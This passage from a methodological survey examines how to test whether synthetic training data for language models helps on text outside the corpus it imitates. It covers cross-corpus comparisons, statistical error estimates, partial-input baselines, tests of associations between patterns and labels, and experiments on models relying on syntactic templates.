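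*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which trained agents to use synthetic websites, provides evidence that checking synthetic data helps. Its full method, which verifies the sites, raised success by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points on three outside benchmarks compared with ordinary training on unchecked sites, though other parts of the method may have contributed. Goel and colleagues also got worse results when they left out their check, but they report this only as a training curve, not for each benchmark. In the same experiment, training on the synthetic questions alone produced no progress, unlike in Kabra and colleagues' work, so some kinds of synthetic data may work only alongside real questions.

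The agents trained on synthetic websites gained most on the two benchmarks most similar in structure to the training sites, which again suggests that distance matters. That comparison doesn't control for how hard the benchmarks are, and neither do Kaya and colleagues' averages. The clearest test of distance is still Li and colleagues' text-to-SQL experiment, which controlled for difficulty. No comparable experiment has varied distance alone for multi-hop questions or translation.

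How the conditions combine is also uncertain. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that transfer from supervised training on worked reasoning depends jointly on the data, the training procedure and the model's ability. So the same synthetic dataset can improve one model's performance on text from outside the domain but not another's.

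## Detecting the effect by comparing corpora

Because the same synthetic dataset can help one model and not another, developers need to test their own combination of data and model. The experiment extends the four-cell comparison:

1. Choose two or more outside corpora that share the imitated corpus's task and labelling rules but differ from it in style.
2. Train one model on real data only, and others on the same real data plus different additions of equal size.
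3. Repeat every training run with several random seeds. The seed controls the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.
4. Test every model on held-out real items from every corpus.

The developer must not use the outside corpora to choose settings or decide when to stop training, because doing so fits the model to those corpora as well.

### Choosing the outside corpora

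Two corpora can use the same label for different things. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 review, describes one dataset limited to hatred of women and immigrants, another limited to racism and sexism, and two that include any type of hate. A post attacking disabled people would count as hate speech in only the last two. *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) gives examples of similar sentences that are labelled differently in different datasets.

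Conflicts between two corpora's labeling rules can look like failed transfer. Suppose 10% of the items in an outside corpus have the opposite label from the one the imitated corpus's rules would give. A model follows the imitated corpus's rules on 60% of these items before training on the synthetic data, and on 90% afterwards. Its score on them falls from 40% to 10%, which by itself lowers its overall score on the outside corpus by 3 points, although the model has only become better at applying the rules it was taught.

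To check for this, someone who knows the imitated corpus's rules can relabel a few hundred outside items without seeing the original labels. If the two sets of labels often disagree, the developer should correct the conflicting items or find another corpus. When two corpora share only some labels, scoring only the shared ones helps. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) did this for systems that locate objects in images, and accuracy still dropped sharply between datasets, so mismatched label sets did not fully explain the drop. Some of the remaining drop may come from annotators applying the shared labels differently.

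Without such a check, a poor result is hard to interpret. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Cross-domain Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2025) did not confirm that synthetic data helps identify unstated links between sentences, such as cause or contrast, in a new domain. But the annotators of the two datasets may have applied the labels differently, so inconsistent labeling, as well as the synthetic data, could have contributed to the result.

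Human scores can show whether an outside corpus is harder. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) built new test sets for SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia, from New York Times, Reddit and Amazon text. Human scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, while model scores fell substantially more on two of the three. Harder texts or inconsistent answers would have been a likelier explanation if human scores had fallen as much as the models' scores.

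The imitated corpus's test set also needs checking. In one hate speech dataset in the 2021 review, two users wrote 65% of the hateful posts, and their posts are in both the training and test sets. A model could score well on that test set partly by recognising how those two people write.

### Choosing what to add

A comparison between real data alone and real data plus synthetic data changes several things at once. The second model gets more examples, more text in the imitated corpus's style, and labels from a different source. Two further training sets help separate these, as in this invented example:

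| Training data | Imitated corpus | Outside corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 78% | 70% |
| Plus synthetic data that copies the corpus's phrasing | 84% | 66% |
| Plus an equal amount of extra real data from the same corpus | 83% | 71% |
| Plus an equal amount of synthetic data with the same meanings in varied phrasing | 81% | 73% |

Here the extra real data raised the in-domain score almost as much as the imitative synthetic data did, but it did not lower the outside score, so more training on the imitated corpus doesn't explain the fall. The varied synthetic data came from the same generator and had the same meanings and labels, but it raised both scores. The copied phrasing is therefore the most likely cause of the fall.

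If the extra real data had also lowered the outside score to 66%, the problem would instead be too much training on one corpus, whether people or programs wrote the text. If the varied synthetic data had lowered it that far, wrong labels or an unrealistic mix of meanings would be more likely causes. All four models should train for the same number of steps, with the real-only model repeating its data if necessary, so that longer training can't explain a difference.

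A developer with no spare real data can hold back half of the training set and use it as the third model's added data, which must be new to that model. Zhang and Pavlick came close to this design by comparing equal amounts of real, synthetic and deliberately biased data. But they drew the added real pairs from the MultiNLI training set, so the version already trained on the full set saw only repeats. Their comparison also differs from this design because HANS is a set of template sentences built to expose particular shortcuts, not an independent corpus.

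### The size of the change and its uncertainty

Suppose that each test set in the invented example has 1,000 items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for deciding whether a difference between two scores could be chance. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 78% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.3 points. When two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. At the usual 5% threshold, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

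| | Real only | Plus synthetic | Change | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated corpus | 78% | 84% | +6 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Outside corpus | 70% | 66% | −4 | 2.1 | −1.9 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 10 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The last row combines the two above it: 6 − (−4) = 10, and √(1.75² + 2.08²) = 2.7.

The fall in scores outside the imitated corpus is not quite statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −8.1 to +0.1 points, so the true change could be zero. The 10-point difference between the changes inside and outside the corpus is clearly significant, with an interval from 4.7 to 15.3. On this evidence the gap between the corpora has widened, but it is not yet clear that people outside the imitated corpus get worse results.

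When both scores rise, comparing the gains in percentage points can mislead. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, while a rise from 60% to 68% removes only a fifth of them. The second gain is larger in points but smaller as a share of errors, so which corpus benefited more depends on the measure. When one score rises and the other falls, both measures give the same answer.

### Paired tests

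The calculation above treats the two models' results on each corpus as independent, but both models answer the same items, and models tend to get the same items right. A paired test uses this by comparing the models item by item.

Suppose that, of the 1,000 outside items, 126 are ones that only the real-only model gets right and 86 are ones that only the other model gets right. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong. If b and c are the two shares, 0.126 and 0.086, the standard error of the change is

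SE = √((b + c − (c − b)²) / n) = 1.45 points

The 4-point fall is now 2.8 standard errors from zero, and its interval runs from −6.8 to −1.2. If the imitated corpus has 58 items that only the first model gets right and 118 that only the second does, the standard error of the 10-point difference drops from 2.7 to 2.0.

These counts are invented but typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. This rule lets readers check published results that don't include item-by-item answers. In the BIRD experiment by Sterbentz and colleagues, the Spider-Realistic score fell by 3.15 points on 508 questions. The rule gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

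Small test sets are a serious limitation even with pairing. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to pass the threshold in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired one. Averaging over repeated answers can reduce the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

The formulas also assume that the items are unrelated. Several questions about the same passage, or about the same database in text-to-SQL, provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading comprehension test. Rewritten test sets such as Spider-Realistic help because each reworded question can be paired with its original, which lets a developer calculate the difference between the two changes for each pair.

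### Variation between training runs

A paired test on two trained models can show that one is better, but not that the training data made the difference, because another run on the same data might give a different result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured.

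Scores can vary much more between training runs on outside text than in domain. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* reports the results of training BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% in domain, but their scores on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. A developer who estimates the variation from in-domain scores could therefore badly underestimate it on outside text.

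If scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, and each condition has k runs, the standard error of a change is roughly

SE = √(SE_items² + 2σ² / k)

where SE_items is the paired standard error from the previous section. Suppose that σ is 2 points on the outside corpus. With one run per condition, the standard error of the 4-point fall rises from 1.45 to 3.2, and the fall is no longer significant. With five runs it is 1.9, and the fall just passes the threshold. The formula slightly overstates the error, because some of the variation between runs already appears in the item-by-item differences. On the other hand, five runs give only a rough estimate of σ.

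Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of runs per condition needed for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points, leaving aside the choice of test items:

k ≈ 2 × (3.24σ / Δ)²

For a 4-point fall, this gives 6 runs if σ is 2 and 26 if σ is 4.4. Many developers can't do 26 runs, and they should report the fall as uncertain.

More runs do not compensate for too few test items because, as Wang points out, repeated runs on the same items do not show how the score would change with other, equally suitable items. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) propose the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that accounts for variation across both runs and test items. It draws random samples of the runs and the test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. After many repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the total uncertainty.

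When two corpora are compared, each repetition should use the same sample of runs for both and a separate sample of items for each. Each trained model is tested on both corpora, so an unlucky run may lower both scores. Using the same sample of runs keeps each run's two scores paired.

### Slicing the in-domain test set

The in-domain test set can also show where the gain comes from. The developer assigns each item a pattern, such as its syntactic template, and checks whether that pattern occurs in the synthetic data. The change in score is then calculated separately for items whose pattern occurs there and items whose pattern doesn't. In the invented example, the 6-point gain might break down like this:

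| Pattern in the synthetic data? | Items | Real only | Plus synthetic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 600 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| No | 400 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 78% | 84% | +6 |

The real-only model already does better on the first group, so those items are probably easier. Comparing the changes in accuracy on covered and uncovered templates, instead of the accuracies themselves, accounts for this. The changes differ by 10 points, with an unpaired standard error of 3.7 points. The standard error is larger than before because each group is smaller, but the difference still passes the threshold.

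A model that gains only on familiar patterns may have properly learned to handle those sentences, so the gain doesn't prove a shortcut. The slices still give a prediction for the outside corpus. If 20% of its items have a pattern from the synthetic data, and the changes match those in domain (10 points on these items, none on the rest), the outside score should rise by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Lower coverage alone would shrink the gain but not turn it into a loss. A 4-point fall would be 6 points below the prediction, which would suggest that the synthetic data are causing errors on outside text. But with 1,000 items per corpus, the standard error of that shortfall is about 3.3 points in an unpaired calculation, so confirming it would take a paired test or more items.

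The developer should define the patterns before looking at the scores. If there is no real effect, one of 20 unrelated definitions would still be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance. Recording how often each pattern occurs in the real training data is also useful, since patterns that the generator copied are likely to be common there.

### Writing new test items

When no suitable outside corpus exists, people can write one. The writers should see the task and the labelling rules but no examples from the imitated corpus, because examples would lead them to copy its style. GSM1k's writers were shown examples from GSM8K, the corpus they were imitating, which suits a test for leakage. For text-to-SQL, a writer could look at a database and write questions they would want it to answer, and an expert could then write the SQL queries using the imitated corpus's conventions.

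Two new test sets that cover the same meanings, one imitating the old style and one deliberately departing from it, are better than one. If the synthetic data's benefit disappears on both, leakage or overfitting to the original test items is a likely explanation. If it disappears only on the set with the different style, the change of phrasing is the likelier cause.

A low score on a new test set means little without another model's score for comparison, because a new set is rarely exactly as hard as the old one. Researchers therefore have to test the real-only model on the new sets too. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes an attempt to repeat the process that produced ImageNet, a well-known image classification dataset. Models scored lower on the new images, and the leading explanation was small differences in how the researchers had selected them. The researchers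 could have made the scores even lower by selecting different images that were still correctly labelled.

### Held-out synthetic data

Some developers test on held-out synthetic data. Such a test can't show whether a model relies on a copied pattern, because the generator put the same pattern into both the training and test data.

Good quality control doesn't solve this. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading comprehension tests, CondaQA (about negation) and DROP (about quantities). After many rounds of refining the prompts, 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions were valid, and language researchers often preferred the generated material to the human originals. The difficulty comparison used only items for which at least two of three people also agreed on the answer.

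| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. Llama was a partial exception on CondaQA, because it got every version of a question right less often when the versions were generated. GPT-4o came last on the human-written CondaQA questions and first on the generated ones. Some of this reordering may be chance, because the generated sets had only about 400 questions in total. These models are now old, and a newer generator might write harder questions. But none of the five had been trained on the generated questions,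 and a model trained on similar ones would have a further advantage.

Despite this weakness, synthetic tests are common where real text is private. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) combines a survey with 13 case studies on text such as patient messages and ambulance reports. Nearly all the case studies test only on held-out synthetic text. In one, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages from patients recovering from caesarean sections, each with a severity fixed in advance. A model trained on these messages classified the severity of held-out ones with 97.5% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 98.0% with no training, perhaps because it was recognising its own way of expressing severity. Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge that a model may do worse on real text in ways that such tests can't detect.

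Their one exception is a study of patients' questions about medication. The researchers labelled 5,000 real forum questions, added synthetic examples of the rare dangerous ones to the training data, and tested on real questions. The best models scored 0.90 on macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, compared with 0.80 for the baseline without synthetic data. But the baseline was also a simpler kind of model, so the difference can't be attributed to the synthetic data alone.

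Testing on another generator's output is somewhat better than testing on the same one's, although two language models may share many habits.

### Real test items from a single corpus

Real test items are not enough to detect the effect if they all come from the corpus that the synthetic data imitates. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data Augmentation on Discourse-Pragmatic Function Classification*, Sorahi, Tang and Kazemian (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish four uses of the word "look", such as a call for attention ("look, this matters") and an interjection ("oh, look!"). They had 410 examples from the British National Corpus, of which 287 were calls for attention and only 18 were interjections. Llama 3.1 wrote more examples of the three rarer uses, and two annotators checked every one.

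The study has several of the controls described above. All the test items are real, the five versions of the synthetic data are equal in size, and the researchers repeated the experiment on five random splits of the corpus. Accuracy rose from 66.8% with real data only to between 72.7% and 74.8% with the synthetic data, and every version improved accuracy in all five splits.

However, each division has only 82 test items, including three or four interjections. All five divisions also draw on the same 410 examples, so they are not independent, and the study's significance tests probably overstate how certain the gain is. The study also lacks a comparison with an equal amount of extra real data, which would be hard to find for such rare uses. An easier control would have been to give the rare real examples more weight in training. This might have achieved much of the same gain, since the synthetic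 data made the classifier choose the rare uses more readily but did not improve how well it ranked the possible answers.

The design also can't show whether the classifier learned a surface pattern. With early prompts, Llama began every example of one use with "look, the thing is", and the researchers changed the prompts to prevent this. In the final data, the interjections come in three-sentence scenes, while examples of two other uses are shorter. Sorahi and colleagues did not check whether the real examples differ in the same way. If they do, a classifier could use length to raise its score on this corpus and then do worse on conversations transcribed in shorter or longer extracts. To find out, the same two annotators could label examples of "look" from another collection of conversations, and the researchers could test the existing classifiers on them.

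## Testing the data and the model for reliance on patterns

Comparing results across corpora can show that a gain doesn't transfer, but it requires a suitable second corpus and repeated training runs, and it doesn't identify the pattern responsible. Less demanding tests search for the pattern in the synthetic data before training, or check whether a trained model uses it.

### Models that see only part of the input

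A partial-input test hides part of the input that the task requires and checks whether a classifier can still predict the answer. In natural language inference, the classifier usually sees only the second sentence, so it can't work out whether that sentence follows from the first. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) used this test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on photo captions, and found that the dataset's crowdworkers had left clues to the labels. For example, they often made a sentence neutral (neither entailed nor contradicted) by adding a purpose to the action in the caption.

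In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions written for SNLI's crowdworkers and had each model write new second sentences for a third of the training captions. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence chose the right label for 72% of the human-written sentences and 86% to 96% of the model-written ones, compared with about 33% for guessing.

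Individual words predicted many of the labels. In Mistral's data, 99% of the uses of "There" were in entailed sentences. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its uses of "swimming" were in contradictions. Some of the clues probably came from the prompt, whose example of a neutral sentence contains "Someone" and "catch", two words that marked Llama's neutral sentences. Checking the labels would not have exposed these patterns, because Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's in samples of 300 pairs.

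A similar test for copied sentence patterns would replace every word with its part-of-speech tag and train a classifier to predict a feature of the answer, such as whether a question needs SQL's counting operator. If the classifier does much better on synthetic questions than on an equal number of real ones, the generator has tied sentence form more closely to the answer than it is in real questions. Another quick check is to train a classifier on real examples and test it on synthetic ones. *EPSVec* (2026) reports that several generators' texts were much easier to label than real text, and suggests they were "overly label-obvious".

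A high partial-input score doesn't always indicate a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Without seeing the question, a model could pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. That inference uses much of the knowledge the question tests.

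In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options and found both strategies. GPT-5 answered up to 55.7% of the school science questions in ARC correctly. When models tried to reconstruct the missing question, they got its meaning right in 83% of the cases they went on to answer correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. These figures rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they chose, and some models may have seen the questions in training.

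A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of such patterns either, because a pattern may be visible only in the full input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) examined the SNLI pairs that classifiers could not solve from the second sentence alone. Adding one word from the first sentence made 15% of them solvable.

### Associations between patterns and labels

To find out which patterns give away the label, a developer can test them one at a time. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test for a proportion:

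z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples with the pattern, p is the share of them that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the pattern carried no information. Suppose a syntactic template occurs in 400 examples of a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative labels, and 260 of the 400 are positive. Then p is 0.65, p₀ is 0.5, and

z = (0.65 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 400) = 0.15 / 0.025 = 6

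The share is six standard errors above chance. A developer who tests many patterns needs a stricter threshold. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI and divided their 1% significance level by that number, which gives a threshold of about z = 5. The template, with a z of 6, would still exceed that threshold.

The z value depends on both the strength of an association and the amount of evidence for it. With 40 examples instead of 400, the same 65% share gives a z of only 1.9. With 40,000, a share of 51.3% passes the strict threshold, although so weak an association would hardly help a model. The developer should therefore report p as well as z. Related examples, like related test items, provide less evidence than independent ones, for instance if a generator made all 400 from the same 20 seed questions.

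Generating more data doesn't weaken the association between a pattern and a label. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer who discards a share r of the examples that contradict the pattern and replaces them with new ones. The pattern then agrees with the label in 1/(2 − r) of the examples that carry it, however many examples the writer produces. Agreement reaches 65% when the writer discards about 46% of the counterexamples.

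### What an association does not prove

Even a very strong association may be legitimate. Gardner and colleagues argue that any link between a single word and a label is spurious if the aim is to test language understanding, because context can reverse the effect of almost any word. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that these links differ in whether replacing the word tends to change the label. For example, "pizza" and "amazing" may both occur mostly in positive reviews, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" can reverse it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise distinguishes features that only accompany a label from those the label depends on.

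A syntactic template is usually more like "pizza", since a question's wording can change without changing the correct query. But someone who knows the task has to judge this, because the z value is the same in both cases.

A z near zero isn't conclusive either. In Eisenstein's toy example, "delicious" and "not delicious" can be equally common, as can "disappointing" and "not disappointing". Then neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one reverses it.

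The test also doesn't show what any model has learned. Lovering and colleagues found that a model may ignore a strong association if it can more easily extract the property that defines the task. Gardner and colleagues therefore tested models separately, using single words as inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z values with the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label an average of 7.9 to 14.7 points more probability for the high-z words. For a model trained on RTE, a far smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. The models had evidently learned some of the associations, but one-word inputs are too unnatural to show how much the words matter in a full sentence.

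### Telling synthetic text from real text

Another data test doesn't use labels. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe how to check whether two samples come from the same distribution:

1. Mix equal numbers of real and synthetic examples and mark each with its source.
2. Shuffle the mixture and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier to predict the source.
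4. Measure its accuracy on the n test examples.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, allowing for a standard error of 1/(2√n).

With 1,000 test examples, the standard error is 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 55% would be clear evidence of a difference. The classifier's most confident predictions and the features it weights most heavily indicate what the difference is.

Classifiers can often tell synthetic text from real text easily. Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, had three versions of GPT-2 write news headlines. Judging by their scores, a classifier separated these from real headlines with about 95% to 98% accuracy. GPT-2 is very old, but the output of newer generators can be just as easy to recognise. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a word-based classifier distinguished the output of seven generators from one collection of human text almost perfectly,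 even after another model had rewritten the output. The paper doesn't claim that this would work against all human writing.

A classifier's accuracy at telling synthetic data from the imitated corpus is easy to misread as a test for copied patterns. Accuracy can be low because the generator copied the patterns well, or high because of a harmless difference such as tidier punctuation. A more informative test is to train a classifier to tell the imitated corpus from an outside corpus, then apply it to the synthetic data. If it assigns nearly all the synthetic data to the imitated corpus, that data is unlikely to help much with the outside corpus's style. The two corpora should cover similar subjects, or the classifier may recognise the topic instead.

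### RadAnnotate and the limits of similarity

A high similarity score between synthetic and real text can be misleading, though some developers treat it as a sign of quality. For example, the synthetic chest X-ray reports that Shetty and colleagues wrote with the RadAnnotate pipeline had an average similarity of 0.877 to the real ones, higher than the similarity between real reports and their own nearest neighbours. The two sets also largely overlapped on a plot.

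Shetty and colleagues trained a separate model to find each of four types of medical term. They then retrained each model with about 30% as many synthetic sentences as real ones. The scores are F1, which combines the share of real terms found with the share of predictions that are correct.

| Type of term | Real only | Synthetic only | Real plus synthetic | Change from adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
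| Anatomy | 93.15 | 91.19 | 91.06 | −2.1 |
| Finding, present | 85.19 | 84.16 | 80.83 | −4.4 |
| Finding, absent | 95.39 | 93.73 | 92.01 | −3.4 |
| Finding, uncertain | 75.64 | 75.61 | 77.78 | +2.1 |

The synthetic reports could almost replace the real ones, but adding them to the real ones lowered three of the four scores. The changes are small, the study doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs, and the one gain was measured on only 41 test sentences.

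Shetty and colleagues suspect that missing labels in the synthetic reports contributed to their results. They searched those reports for the 500 most common terms of each type from the real reports. Between 23% and 53% of the matches had no label, although this method overcounts missing labels because it ignores context. A text similarity score can't detect missing labels. But missing labels don't fully explain the results. They should teach a model to overlook findings, yet the model trained only on synthetic reports found 80.1% of the findings present, slightly more than the 79.2% found by the model trained on real ones. The model trained on both found 72.7%.

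The value of the synthetic reports also depended on the amount of real data. With only 50 real examples of uncertain findings, adding 50 synthetic ones made by the same method raised the average F1 over five runs from 60.5 to 71.0. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) reports something similar for patent classification, where the correlation between similarity and usefulness changed sign as the amount of real data grew.

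Simionescu and Costa isolated one reason for such results in an artificial classification task. As they replaced more of the added examples with copies of the training data, the added examples became more similar to the real ones but helped less, because copies contain nothing new. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) therefore measures similarity separately from breadth, which is how much of the real data's variety the synthetic text covers. In its experiments with versions of GSM8K, models trained on broader data were more accurate. None of these measures shows whether a model has learned to use a particular pattern, which requires testing the model itself.

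### One sentence form per subject area

In the 2025 experiment described earlier, Shaib and colleagues gave each relation in a set of Wikipedia facts its own neutrally worded syntactic template. The training data had 21,606 examples from 17 relations, such as a place's country or a work's genre. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

They then asked for the same facts with five kinds of prompt. These are the versions for a place's country:

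| Prompt | Wording | Kept from training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | Words, template and meaning |
| Synonym | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | Template and meaning |
| Antonym | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | Template |
| Disfluent | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | Template |
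| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | Meaning |

Each prompt also had a cross-area version, which used another relation's template. For example, a prompt asking for a place's country might use the template for genres. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Template from | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
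|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Same area | 93 | 91 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| 1B | Another area | 42 | 40 | 41 | 25 | 44 |
| 7B | Same area | 92 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| 7B | Another area | 51 | 43 | 49 | 27 | 63 |
| 13B | Same area | 94 | 93 | 93 | 13 | 84 |
| 13B | Another area | 40 | 42 | 56 | 24 | 50 |

Scores on exact prompts fell by 41 to 54 points when the template came from another area. The largest model was no more resistant to this drop than the smallest, although it handled paraphrases within an area much better. Models without instruction tuning gave similar results.

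Some of the wrong answers show what the models had learned. A model completed a sentence about Catalonia with "Spain" when given the right template, but with "province" when given the template that had always been used to say what kind of thing something is. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to use sentence form as a signal of the subject. But because the wording was neutral, form was the only signal of which fact to give, so "province" was a reasonable answer. The experiment doesn't show how much a model would rely on form if the words also made the meaning clear, as they usually do in real data.

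The models also needed more than the sequence of part-of-speech tags, since they scored at most 27% on the disfluent prompts, which keep that sequence. The antonym prompt for countries keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original, while the disfluent one keeps only "to", so the models may have relied partly on these small words. The antonym prompt also reverses the meaning poorly, because to "lack" a "detachment" is to be attached. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that syntax overrode meaning.

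### What the score profiles mean

Shaib and colleagues interpret the scores as a set, because several kinds of behaviour can produce the same score on one prompt.

| Behaviour | Scores with templates from the same area | Scores with templates from other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Has not learned the task | Low | Low |
| Understands the task | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase; low on antonym and disfluent | The same |
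| Has memorised the fact | High on all five | High on all five |
| Has memorised the prompt | High on exact only | Not needed to identify it |
| Links words with an area | High on exact and synonym; low on antonym and disfluent | Low |
| Links syntax with an area | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Low |

Memorised facts are the main thing that can be mistaken for reliance on syntax. Shaib and colleagues open with a model that answers "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" A model that strongly associates Paris with France could give that answer whatever the sentence form. Within one area, its scores would look like those of a model that relies on syntax, so telling the two apart requires testing in other areas too.

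Even then, memorisation can look like reliance on syntax. If a fact appeared in only one sentence form during training, the model might recall it when given a similar sentence but not a different one. To rule this out, a researcher could test facts that the model could already recall before fine-tuning and that the fine-tuning data left out. If scores still dropped with another area's template, the drop would be hard to attribute to memory of a training sentence.

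### The procedure for finished models

Researchers usually can't control a finished model's training data, so Shaib and colleagues adapted the test:

1. Take templates from a dataset that the model probably trained on, or extract common ones with a program.
2. Combine every test item with every exact template and record which combinations the model gets right.
3. Treat the templates that work for an item as "in-domain" and those that fail as "cross-domain". Drop the items that the model gets right with every template.
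4. Test the synonym, antonym, disfluent and paraphrase versions, and compare the two groups.

They applied it to parts of FlanV2, a training collection that puts existing datasets into fixed templates. The table shows the percentage of Sentiment140 tweets whose sentiment was labeled correctly. The first figure in each cell is in-domain and the second is cross-domain.

| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
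|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 → 44 | 50 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 88 → 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |

On E-SNLI, a set of inference questions, synonym scores fell by 15 points for OLMo-2, 31 for GPT-4o mini and 23 for GPT-4o, but only 3 for Llama 4. Shaib and colleagues conclude that OLMo-2 and the GPT models rely on links between syntax and area, while Llama 4 has probably memorised the items.

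The third step makes this conclusion doubtful, because the model's answers define the groups. Suppose a model doesn't link syntax with subject areas, but some combinations of tweet and template are easier for it than others. It gets 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half right with every version of the prompt. Of the combinations it gets right with the exact prompt, 75% are easy, so it should score 75% on their synonym versions. Of those it gets wrong, 12.5% are easy, so it should score 37.5% on their synonym versions. The procedure would produce a drop of 37.5 points, about the same as OLMo-2's drop on synonym prompts.

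OLMo-2's paraphrase scores fit this explanation. Paraphrases don't follow the template, so a model that relies on syntax should show a much smaller gap on them than on synonyms, but the gap was 35 points for paraphrases and 37 for synonyms. The groups also seem to be tiny. Llama 4's in-domain scores are all multiples of one sixth, and GPT-4o mini's are multiples of one eighth, which suggests only six and eight items.

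Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models trained on FlanV2. They did not test any reasoning models. For open models like OLMo-2, researchers could group the templates by where they occur in the training data instead of by the model's answers, and use a version of the model trained without those data as a control.

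### Small edits that change the answer

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) divides tests for reliance on patterns into invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the phrasing of a question, and sensitivity tests, which make a minimal change that should alter the answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) builds sensitivity tests from groups of very similar items, called contrast sets, and counts a model as consistent on a set only if it gets every item right.

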